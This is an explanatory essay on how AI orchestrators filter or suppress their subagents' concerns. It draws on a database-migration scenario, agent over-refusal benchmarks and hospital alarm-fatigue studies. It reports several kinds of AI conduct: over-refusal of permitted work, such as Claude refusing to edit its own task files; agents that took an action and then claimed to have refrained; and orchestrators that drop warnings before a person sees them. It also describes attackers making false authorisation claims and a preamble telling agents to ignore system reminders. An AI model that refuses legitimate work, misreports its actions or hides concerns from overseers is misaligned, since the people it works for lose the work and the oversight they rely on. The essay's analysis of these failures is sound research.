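# Filtering and Suppressing Subagents' Concerns in AI Orchestration

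## How an orchestrator comes to decide which concerns a human sees

In AI orchestration, one AI model, the orchestrator, takes a task from a person, splits it into parts, assigns them to other models, called subagents, and reports the result. Subagents usually report to the orchestrator rather than to the person, so the orchestrator is the first to learn when a subagent finds a reason to stop or change the work. Often the person never learns of it, because they read a summary that the orchestrator writes.

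### From the task to the summary

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes the layout as a hub with spokes. The orchestrator assigns sub-tasks, collects the results, handles exceptions and tracks overall progress, while the subagents generally do not see the full task. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing such systems, lists this centralised design among the most widely used.

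The best argument for letting the orchestrator judge concerns is that it sees more of the task than its subagents do. A subagent that sees one table of a database may object to a deletion that makes sense given the whole plan. But the orchestrator knows less about the details, since it has read only a paragraph about files the subagent has opened. Reid and colleagues also warn that the orchestrator's limits can become bottlenecks for the whole system, since its mistakes affect every subagent and the subagents see too little of the task to compensate.

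In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the orchestrator writes a message that summarises one part of the task, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A new subagent normally starts with that message, some standing instructions and a few facts about the project. It does not see the conversation in which the person explained what they wanted. It reads files, runs commands, tries things, and then sends back a summary, which the orchestrator works into its own answer to the person.

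A concern is rewritten at least twice before a person reads it, and sometimes more. In Claude Code, a subagent can start its own subagents, down to a fifth level, and only the top subagent's summary returns to the main conversation. A concern raised at the fifth level therefore has to pass through four other subagents and the orchestrator to reach a person. Anthropic's hosted platform for developers allows only one level of delegation, according to the company's *Multiagent orchestration*.

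The number of subagents has grown too. With Claude Code's "dynamic workflows", the model writes a program that starts the subagents and combines their results. The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the developer Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of new code in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a single run may use up to 1,000 agents, and the user cannot give it input while it runs, except to answer permission prompts.

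A program of this kind determines how some concerns will be handled before anyone has raised them. A sample script in the same documentation starts one subagent per file to look for missing login checks, and its last line removes every empty result from the list. A subagent leaves an empty result when, for example, it stalls on every attempt. The script then omits the unchecked file from the final list without a model judging whether the omission matters. The built-in research workflow handles a similar situation better. If its checking agents cannot check a claim, such as when a technical error occurs, the report lists the claim as unverified rather than refuted.

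### Why the reports are short

A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its programming agent, Codex, describes two problems caused by too much text in that window. "Context pollution" occurs when noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, and "context rot" is the decline in performance as less relevant detail piles up. OpenAI's remedy is to have subagents return summaries instead of raw output.

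In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes using four subagents to restructure part of a program. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and he agreed. The tool then pulled a subagent's complete transcript into the orchestrator's context, adding tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to every later turn. The same thing happened at a second check. Garg concludes that the real use of a subagent is to keep such material out of the orchestrator's context. He calls this a belief, not a measurement, and it rests largely on this one incident.

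Cost is another reason to keep subagents' reports short. Subagents together already use more tokens than a single model on a comparable job, and longer reports would add to the expense. Anthropic lists the use of faster, cheaper models among the benefits of delegating, and in one of its sample configurations a strong model leads while a cheaper one reviews the code. When a weaker model raises an objection, the orchestrator has some reason to prefer its own judgment, even though the weaker model is the one that has read the code.

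The person delegated the work so that they wouldn't have to follow it. Anthropic offers users of dynamic workflows "a single, coordinated answer", and most of them presumably want that.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) says that each round of summarising loses something, and that the losses can include prohibitions and requirements for unusual cases. The passage is about a single model condensing its own long history, but a subagent's report is also a summary. A warning is often the kind of detail that summarising can lose, one sentence about an unusual case at the end of a long and otherwise successful job.

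*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the problems that developers report in open-source projects. The largest category, at 22.0%, is orchestration and execution. It includes loss of context between agents; in one project, the agents kept using the wrong web domain, example.com. The category also includes stalled chains of agents and conflicts over shared tools, so the 22.0% figure doesn't measure how often warnings go missing.

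The form of a subagent's report can matter as much as its length. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents as it needs them, a subagent typically returns a concise summary of its result, the relevant files, and error messages if the execution failed. A warning about a job that succeeded is not an error message, so the subagent has to fit it into the summary. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an orchestrator that audits its subagents' work. The orchestrator must compress their output, reject unsupported claims, and judge each response strictly by the task's instructions, not by general knowledge. These rules are a sensible defence against invented results, but they could also lead the orchestrator to drop a warning about something the instructions never mentioned.

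### What counts as a concern

A concern is anything a subagent reports as a reason to stop, change or check the work. It may be a warning of danger, for example that an update will log every customer out. It may be an objection to the plan, as when the orchestrator wants to switch off a failing test and the subagent argues that the test is right and the program is wrong. It may be a refusal to do a task, such as sending an advertisement to a list that includes people who have unsubscribed. Or it may be a stated doubt about the subagent's own result, for example because it matched two customer records by name alone and they may belong to different people.

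A stated doubt is easier to lose than a refusal. A refusal leaves part of the work undone, so the orchestrator has to deal with it. But when a subagent finishes the work and states a doubt about it, the orchestrator can use the work without passing on the doubt, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives an orchestrator the same role toward its subagents that a business or user normally has toward the model. The orchestrator should treat what subagents send back as information rather than instructions, so their concerns do not bind it. If a subagent writes "stop the migration," the orchestrator should consider the message, but the migration continues until the orchestrator or a person stops it. This rule is sound because a subagent may have read a web page with planted commands, and those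 commands would carry authority if the subagent's reports did. The document also calls for good judgment about all the information the model receives, so the rule does not justify ignoring a concern.

### What an orchestrator can do with a concern

Seven courses are open to it:

- It can answer the concern, for example by telling the subagent that the person has approved the step. On Anthropic's platform a subagent remembers its earlier turns, so the exchange can go back and forth.
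- It can investigate. In *AOrchestra* the orchestrator never acts on the environment directly, so there it would have to send another subagent to look.
- It can change the plan.
- It can give the work to another subagent. The newcomer usually starts fresh, with no trace of the first subagent's objection unless the orchestrator mentions it.
- It can hold the concern for later. When many agents are running, OpenAI has Codex wait for all the results it asked for and then return one consolidated response, so a concern in the first report may wait for the last.
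- It can pass the concern on to a person. Anthropic describes a workflow for support queues that classifies each item, removes duplicates, and then either attempts a fix or turns to a human.
- It can drop the concern and carry on.

Escalation means passing a concern up to the accountable human, who answers for the task and may accept its risks. Discarding a concern means deciding not to escalate it, for whatever reason. After answering a concern or changing the plan, the orchestrator can discard it, and often should, since a person gains little from hearing about a problem that no longer exists. Handing the work to another subagent requires more care, because if the second subagent simply does what the first refused to do, the record of finished work won't show the refusal, and nobody will have replied to it. Filtering means discarding or ranking concerns on their merits and within the orchestrator's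 authority. Suppression means keeping a concern back without answering it, or without the authority to settle it.

Some information reaches the user directly. When a subagent in Claude Code attempts an action that needs permission, the tool shows the user the request, and no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. The user can also open each agent's record during a workflow, and the tool keeps subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default. Neither channel is much use for concerns. A permission prompt depends on the action, so a subagent that has a grave doubt but runs a permitted command won't trigger one. A transcript helps only someone who already suspects that it contains something worth finding.

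### A database moves overnight

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new system overnight. The one engineer on call, who is responsible for the outcome, gives the task to an orchestrator and goes to bed with her phone beside her. The orchestrator divides the work among twenty subagents, which copy tables, convert formats and compare the new records with the old. The last step, scheduled for five in the morning, is to delete the old database. Well before then, the subagents have raised 200 concerns.

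One subagent writes: "Phone numbers in the orders table come in two formats, with and without a country code. The new system accepts only one. Which should I keep?" This duplicates a question another subagent asked about the same table an hour earlier. The orchestrator chose a format then, and the conversion is under way.

Another reads: "I will not copy the table of names, addresses and dates of birth. It contains personal data, and I cannot confirm that anyone has authorised the transfer." The company owns both systems, and the engineer listed that table in her task, but the orchestrator left this out of its message to the subagent. This is an over-refusal, a refusal of a harmless, authorised request.

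One of the 200 reads: "The last step deletes the old database. If the new copy is damaged, the plan relies on last night's backup, and I can find no record that anyone has ever tested it. If the backup does not restore, the customer records are gone."

People who study alarms have terms for how well the orchestrator sorts these concerns. A false alarm is a concern raised when nothing is wrong, like the refusal to copy the addresses. The duplicate is not a false alarm, because the phone numbers did need attention, though they need no more of it. A miss is a real problem that no subagent raises, or that a subagent raises and the orchestrator discards. The base rate is the share of all 200 concerns that are real, before any filtering. The predictive value is the share of the concerns reaching the engineer that are real.

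If the orchestrator forwards every concern, the predictive value equals the base rate. A useful filter raises the predictive value, but a high predictive value does not prove that the filter is good. An orchestrator that wakes the engineer only once, for a real problem, has a perfect predictive value even if it discards ten other real problems.

The orchestrator can fail her by passing on too much or too little. If it forwards all 200 messages, the backup warning may be the 140th, and she may have stopped reading at the 30th. If it lets her sleep and leaves a morning summary that reads "all tables copied, minor issues resolved," she would learn about the backup problem only when she needed the backup.

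## False alarms and over-refusals that an orchestrator is right to discard

Most of the 200 concerns from the database migration should never reach the engineer, because nothing is wrong, somebody has already dealt with the problem, or the problem is too small to wake her for. But the concerns aren't labeled by which of these applies, and a reason that justifies discarding one may not justify discarding another.

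### Five kinds of concern that can stop at the orchestrator

A false alarm is a warning about a problem that doesn't exist. Suppose a subagent warns that 4,000 orders are missing from the new database, but it counted the orders while another subagent was still copying them. The orchestrator can discard the warning once a new count, taken after the copying finishes, shows that no orders are missing. Confidence in the plan is not enough reason to discard it, because the orchestrator would have been just as confident if the orders had gone missing.

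A refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the request was both harmless and authorised. A subagent that refuses to delete the old database because the new copy is damaged is not over-refusing, even though the engineer authorised the deletion, because deleting it would now do harm. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also requires that, when the agent stopped, it still had a safe next action available that could have led to completing the task. The paper excludes ordinary failures of skill unless the agent's record shows that it mistook permitted work for something unsafe or forbidden.

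A duplicate reports a problem that the orchestrator already knows about, in the same place and from the same cause. The orchestrator can check for this by asking whether one fix would settle both reports. A duplicate of a true warning is also true, so an orchestrator that was wrong to drop the original is also wrong to drop the duplicate. Repeated reports can strengthen a warning, as when three subagents search separately for a record of a backup test and none finds one. But three copies of one model that have read the same ambiguous message may only share a misunderstanding. The orchestrator can merge duplicate reports as long as it records how many there were.

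A concern is already answered when someone with the authority to settle it has supplied a fact or a decision that meets the objection. It isn't enough that somebody looked at it. Answers also go out of date, so an approval may not cover what a subagent finds hours later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that permissions may change partway through a long chain of delegation, and that such a change must interrupt the agents, which a single check at the start of the task can't do.

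Finally, a concern can be true but trivial, meaning the harm from ignoring it is too small to be worth a person's time. The orchestrator has to judge this across all the reports together. A garbled accent in one customer's surname is trivial, but the same error in 40,000 surnames means the conversion is broken.

When an orchestrator discards a concern, the subagent was mistaken only if the concern was a false alarm or an over-refusal. An orchestrator that records every discarded concern as a "false positive" will underestimate how reliable its subagents are, and may give the next warning too little weight.

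### Why subagents raise them

A subagent may raise such a concern because the orchestrator's message left something out. *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, includes a rule that orchestrators must make every prompt to a subagent self-contained. Another rule lets subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. The subagent can therefore act, but it learns that a person approved the action only if the orchestrator says so in the prompt. In the migration, the subagent with the table of addresses could copy it at any time but had no evidence that anyone wanted it to.

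A subagent can reasonably doubt that a request is authorised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a failure in which an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent assumes the request is authorised. In a variant, the agent without permission launches a new subagent to do the forbidden thing. To the subagent, such a request may look the same as an honest one. Refusing for lack of authorisation is therefore an over-refusal only if the authorisation exists, and it is usually the orchestrator that has to know whether it does.

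Many refusals also depend more on a request's wording than on its substance. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending computer systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

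The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the explanation suggested by Campbell and colleagues is still useful. Anyone can falsely claim to be authorised, and attackers often do, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign.

A newer case from Yang and colleagues shows that a model that misjudges wording can refuse harmless requests and carry out harmful ones. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and publish an item about a student's achievements. The task was harmless, but the model refused without calling a single tool, citing the word "penetrate". Given a blandly worded request from the same set, it wrote a bulletin based on cultural stereotypes, emailed it out and posted it on a public forum.

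### When the subagent knows more

In the cases so far, the orchestrator was better informed than the subagent, but often it isn't. *Kaer* (2026), which presents a method for replanning when a subagent gets stuck, lists when a subagent may stop. A website may require a login that retrying won't get past. An input may lack a value the calculation needs. Or an earlier subtask's result may contradict evidence the subagent has verified itself, in which case the subagent declines to build on that result.

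Suppose the migration plan lists a table of invoices as empty and due for removal. A subagent opens the table, finds 12,000 rows from the past week and refuses to delete it. The orchestrator has a wider view of the migration, but its information about this table is out of date. If it relies on the plan to class this as an over-refusal, it is trusting outdated information over what the subagent found in the table.

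*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes how a judge can mistake an honest refusal for an unfaithful one. Of the paper's 1,024 test items, 336 asked an agent for data that its tool did not provide. An agent that refused for this reason was telling the truth, but a judge that could not see the tool's description labelled the refusal unfaithful. A human annotator reviewed ten of these labels and confirmed none. Where the tool did cover the request, unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74%. Ten labels is a small sample, but the mechanism is clear, and the paper expects it to distort published over-refusal rates wherever evaluators judge a refusal without seeing what the agent had to work with. An orchestrator that sees only a two-line refusal is in much the same position as that judge.

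The orchestrator is usually the more reliable source on what the person wants and has permitted, but the subagent is more reliable on the contents of a file or the state of a system it has inspected. Many concerns involve both. When the subagent refused to copy the table of addresses, it had seen the personal data but had never been told about the approval. The orchestrator can correct it about the approval, but has no grounds for disputing that the table contains personal data unless it opens the table.

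### How often agents refuse wrongly

A raw refusal rate isn't very informative, since a model that refuses everything never does anything forbidden. Three benchmarks from 2026 therefore pair tasks an agent should carry out with similar ones it shouldn't.

Yang and colleagues write each task in four versions, which share a setting and tools but differ in how risky the task looks and in whether the agent may do it. One set concerns a $50,000 invoice. In the version that looks dangerous but is permitted, the agent must "inject a fabricated invoice" into a log inside an isolated test environment. The version that looks routine but is forbidden speaks of preparing for an audit, and has the agent put an adjusted amount into the company's real financial system. The benchmark has 1,000 such sets, and Yang and colleagues ran 17 models and agent programs on them. Some of the results:

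| Model | Completed permitted tasks that look risky | Blocked forbidden tasks that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can also fail a task for lack of skill, so the middle column does not measure refusals alone. But the last two rows suggest that refusals account for many of the failures. The "uncensored" model, a version altered to refuse less, completed 53 points more of the permitted tasks than the ordinary version, so those tasks were evidently doable. It also blocked 31 points fewer of the forbidden ones.

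People fear that trade-off when they try to make a model refuse less, but its size varies. Kimi K3 blocked as many forbidden tasks as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted ones, so most of GPT-5.5's caution on the permitted tasks did not make it safer on this test. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on model that rewrites an agent's reasoning just before it acts. With it, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the forbidden ones. An untrained version of the same add-on raised completion to 46.7% but cut blocking to 87.6%. Across all four versions of the tasks, however, even the trained add-on lowered GPT-5.5's safety score, from 99.4% to 95.5%.

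The permitted tasks use alarming language on purpose, and few orchestrators would ask a subagent to "inject" or "penetrate" anything, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would refuse seven in ten ordinary subtasks. Some of the labels are also debatable. Nothing in the request about the school bulletin indicates that anyone gave permission to enter the system, and a cautious person might have asked.

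*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses longer exchanges, averaging 14.7 turns, in which a simulated user may keep pressing the agent after it declines. It labels each exchange as a safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate (if, for example, a tool broke down), based on the rules in force and the actual state of the system. It also pairs some attacks with a "safe twin". In one pair, the agent has a confidential finance report. In the attack, the user asks the agent to share it with an outsider without the required approval, while in the safe twin the user asks the agent to share it with an authorised colleague in the finance department.

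In preliminary results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an over-refusal rate of 7% and an unsafe-completion rate of 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 17% and 4%, and Mistral Large 3 had 33% and 58%. The over-refusal rates on the safe twins were close to the overall ones, at 6%, 16% and 32%. Mistral Large 3 had the highest of both rates, so an orchestrator working with such a model learns little from the fact that it refused and has to look at the reason.

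In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether agents know when to stop, mostly in cases that don't involve malice. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks ask for a nonstop flight, but the second also requires at least one stop, so the agent should query the contradiction. Averaged over 17 models, agents carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should have declined or queried. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

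The 19.4% that agents wrongly failed to carry out includes tasks they lacked the skill to do, so the over-refusal rate must be lower. Most of these models more often made the opposite mistake of acting when they should have held back, so an orchestrator that assumes all its subagents are overcautious will be wrong about most of them. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 91.7% of the tasks it should have done but held back on only 43.6% of those it should not have done. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back more reliably (79.0%) than it acted (76.5%).

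Liu and colleagues also found 115 runs in which the agent took an action it should have held back from, then claimed to have refrained. These made up 2.6% of the runs in which it should have held back. So even when a refusal looks groundless, the orchestrator should check whether the agent took the action anyway. Otherwise it may reassign the work and have it done twice.

### The files that Claude would not edit

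*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents build machine-learning models. Each agent got a folder containing a dataset, a training script to improve and an evaluation script it was not allowed to change. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code that needed a malware audit, and refused to modify them. These runs typically ended with no edits to the training script and no saved model.

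This was an over-refusal on any definition. The researchers had supplied the files, and improving on the training script was the whole task.

The surrounding software probably contributed. In Hacker News' *Regression*, a user of Anthropic's hosted agents complains that the system attaches an instruction to check for malware to every file Claude reads. Claude checks, finds nothing, and still takes the instruction as a ban on writing code, so it quits. The user pays for each of these sessions. That is one person's account, but Bolt, a service for building web applications with AI, also posted an incident notice about Opus 4.7. The model sometimes commented on whether normal code was malicious, and in some cases it paused or failed to finish. Bolt called it a formatting issue, suggested that customers switch to another Claude model in the meantime, and later deployed a fix.

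Kampa and colleagues had no fix to deploy, so they added a preamble before the task for all seven agents in the study. It told each agent that the workspace files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal system reminders suggesting otherwise. In the counted runs, all from April 2026, Opus 4.7 still refused once in 35 attempts. Kampa and colleagues do not report how many refusals occurred before the change, so readers cannot tell how much the preamble helped or which part of it helped.

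Claude had treated the files as a stranger's, and the statement about ownership corrects that mistake. The statement is a little too broad, since the evaluation script was in the same folder and was off limits. "We wrote the training script for this task, and you may edit it" would have been more exact. Still, the original statement would change the mind of a reasonable agent that had refused for the reason Claude gave.

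The instruction to ignore reminders covers a whole kind of warning and includes no facts about the files, so it would apply even when a file really did contain malware. This hardly mattered in the benchmark, because each agent worked in an isolated folder under a rule against using the internet. In a company's code, where some files do come from strangers, the same instruction could disable a check that somebody added for good reason. An attacker would also write exactly this instruction, so a well-trained model ought to be suspicious of it.

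The researchers could not rewrite Anthropic's reminder, but they could have told the agent what it was for: "The malware check is meant for code from outside. These files come from us. If you find something suspicious in one of them, leave that file alone and report it." This would address the same misunderstanding and leave the check in place.

### What an answer to a refusal contains

A legitimate answer gives the subagent new information that bears on its objection. For the table of addresses, the orchestrator might write: "The engineer's instructions, in your folder, list this table by name. The company owns both databases. The approval covers copying the table to the new system tonight and nothing else. If you find data in it that the instructions don't mention, stop and tell me."

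The pointer to the instructions is needed because a bare claim of approval is weak evidence. In the tests by Asif and colleagues, a simulated attacker may answer an agent's questions about authorisation by claiming that someone has already approved the request. When the attacker could adapt to the agent's replies in this way, the unsafe-completion rate of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 1% to 4%. A subagent that accepts any confident assurance is easy to fool, so the orchestrator should offer evidence that the subagent can check for itself. The approval also needs limits, because otherwise the subagent may treat permission to copy one table as permission to copy the next. The last sentence lets the subagent object again if it finds something new.

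The orchestrator can't pass on authority that it doesn't have. If the engineer never listed the table, nothing the orchestrator tells the subagent can resolve the refusal, and rewording the task until some subagent complies would only hide the missing authorization. A message also can't settle an objection based on something the subagent saw, such as the 12,000 invoices in the supposedly empty table. The orchestrator has to open the table itself or send another subagent, which should receive the objection so that it knows what to look for.

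## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

After an orchestrator has answered the concerns it can, it must decide how many of the rest to send to a person. Each message may make that person slightly less likely to read the next. Hospitals have struggled with the same problem since at least the 1990s. In intensive care, a monitor tracks each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. Prescribing software similarly shows written warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations.

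Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms when most alarms need no action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2010 case in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the patient's death.

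### Why people stop responding

One explanation is overload, meaning that there are more alarms than anyone has time for. Suppose the engineer in the database migration can read only 30 of the 200 messages, and they arrive in no useful order. She then has a 15% chance of reading the warning about the untested backup. Removing any 100 of the other messages, true or false, would double that chance. If overload is the problem, people's response to alarms should depend on how many they get and how busy they are.

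Another is learned distrust, in which people who have found most alarms to be false expect the next one to be false too. Psychologists have observed a pattern called probability matching, in which the share of alarms people respond to is about the same as the share that have proved real. If one alarm in ten is real and they all sound alike, someone who behaves this way answers one in ten, and so leaves nine out of ten real ones unanswered. Fixing this requires removing false alarms specifically, because removing alarms at random would leave the share of real ones the same.

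Habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated signal, even one that is accurate every time. If people habituate to alarms, a new alarm should work well at first and then less and less, and changing its sound or wording should bring back some of the response.

People may also ignore an alarm because ignoring it is the right thing to do, which looks the same as fatigue in a hospital's records.

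### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

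Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. That figure covers only six types of heart-rhythm alarm, and one patient accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. Of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 32.3% were false, compared with 96.7% of those for one kind of slow rhythm. A nurse who learned from the slow-rhythm alarms to distrust the monitor would also distrust its ventricular fibrillation alarms, most of which were true.

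The monitor often had the information it needed to avoid a false alarm. For the patient with 45% of the alarms, the signal was faint in six of the electrodes' seven views of the heart, so the monitor kept missing heartbeats, but the seventh view was strong enough to count them. In another case, six views showed what looked like a lethal rhythm, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen did not display the seventh view, so a nurse glancing at it would have seen an emergency. An orchestrator similarly causes needless refusals when it doesn't pass the engineer's approval on to its subagents.

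Other alarms were accurate but useless. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, and the monitor's upper limit was set at 130. It raised 15,296 alarms about the rhythm and 15,433 about the rate. This patient's alarms averaged 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody did.

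Of these alarms, 3,861 were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each attack by itself, 168 were true, and only 12 of those lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, one of whom survived.

### How long nurses take to come

The San Francisco study measured alarms but not how nurses responded to them. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, for 210 hours in all. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

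They then took the potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. All times are in minutes:

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, half of alarms answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
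|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The support for alarm fatigue comes from the modelled response times, which rise steadily. In the times observed on the ward, nurses who had received 80 or more useless alarms still answered half of the new ones as quickly as ever, but took almost an hour to answer three-quarters. They may have begun to choose which alarms to answer, but they would have had little information to base that choice on, since the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

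The last row is weak evidence because it covers only 58 alarms. The study was also too small to adjust for workload. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be sicker than the others, and the nurse may respond slowly because she is busy. Bonafide and colleagues claim only that their result is consistent with alarm fatigue. The result also doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because overload, distrust and habituation all predict slower responses here.

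A larger study of the same kind helps explain the nurses' slow responses. According to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, researchers filmed 551 hours of care on a children's medical unit and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. That is one in 235, or about one actionable alarm every eleven hours. Running to every alarm would have left a nurse little time for other work. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

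Hospital staff seem to keep responding quickly to serious alarms, even when alarms are frequent, if they can tell which ones are serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, while fewer than five extra an hour did the same for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient, but the results suggest that labelling alarms by severity can achieve much of what filtering them would, if staff trust the labels.

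### Air traffic controllers did not cry wolf

Air traffic control offers a test of whether false alarms breed distrust. Controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft appear to be heading too close to each other, and many of these alerts are false. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts and found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but the study found no evidence that the ignored alerts were true or that controllers in those centres responded more slowly. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), drew on five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close. With so few facilities to compare, it could have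 missed a modest effect.

Unlike the nurses, the controllers could assess the danger for themselves. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could check an alert against what they saw, and they often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. A nurse in the corridor can't see the patient behind the door, so she can judge an alarm only by how often it has been right before. Controllers relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise, which supports this explanation.

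The alerts were also much more accurate than hospital alarms. About 45% were false, compared with about 99% on the children's ward. The study therefore doesn't show whether controllers would stay responsive if their alerts were far less accurate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts from one such system, in West Africa, as false.

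Estimates of how many alerts are nuisances also depend on the counting method. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between cruising aircraft were nuisances, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when air traffic controllers responded. A correct alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

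### Written warnings to doctors

Subagents write their concerns, so written alerts to doctors are a closer comparison than audible alarms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a test, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

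Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or habituation explains why clinicians ignore reminders. For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, the likelihood of accepting any reminder fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. A clinician's number of patients and visits made no difference.

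This partly supports the idea that alerts overload clinicians within a visit. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, when overload should have led them to accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between the patients explains this result.

Clinicians may reject repeated alerts because they have learned to distrust them, or because they are standing by an earlier decision. Ancker and colleagues treat a repeat as a proxy for an uninformative alert, which would make this a case of learned distrust. But when clinicians had rejected a reminder the first time, they rejected 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Many of these clinicians may have been standing by their first decision. For example, a doctor who knows that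 a patient tolerates a drug has good reason to reject every repeat of a warning about it.

The study found almost no evidence of habituation. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline, and that was a flu vaccine reminder, which applies to fewer patients late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands a year, so they may have been used to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation probably occurs, but the evidence for it here is weaker than the evidence against sending people the same message twice.

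### Many dismissals are correct

Doctors dismiss most alerts, and whether that is bad depends on which ones they dismiss. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions over three years. Across all the types of alert studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type. It was 98% for duplicate drug warnings and 96.5% for allergy warnings, but only 2.2% when the software proposed a different drug because of the patient's kidneys.

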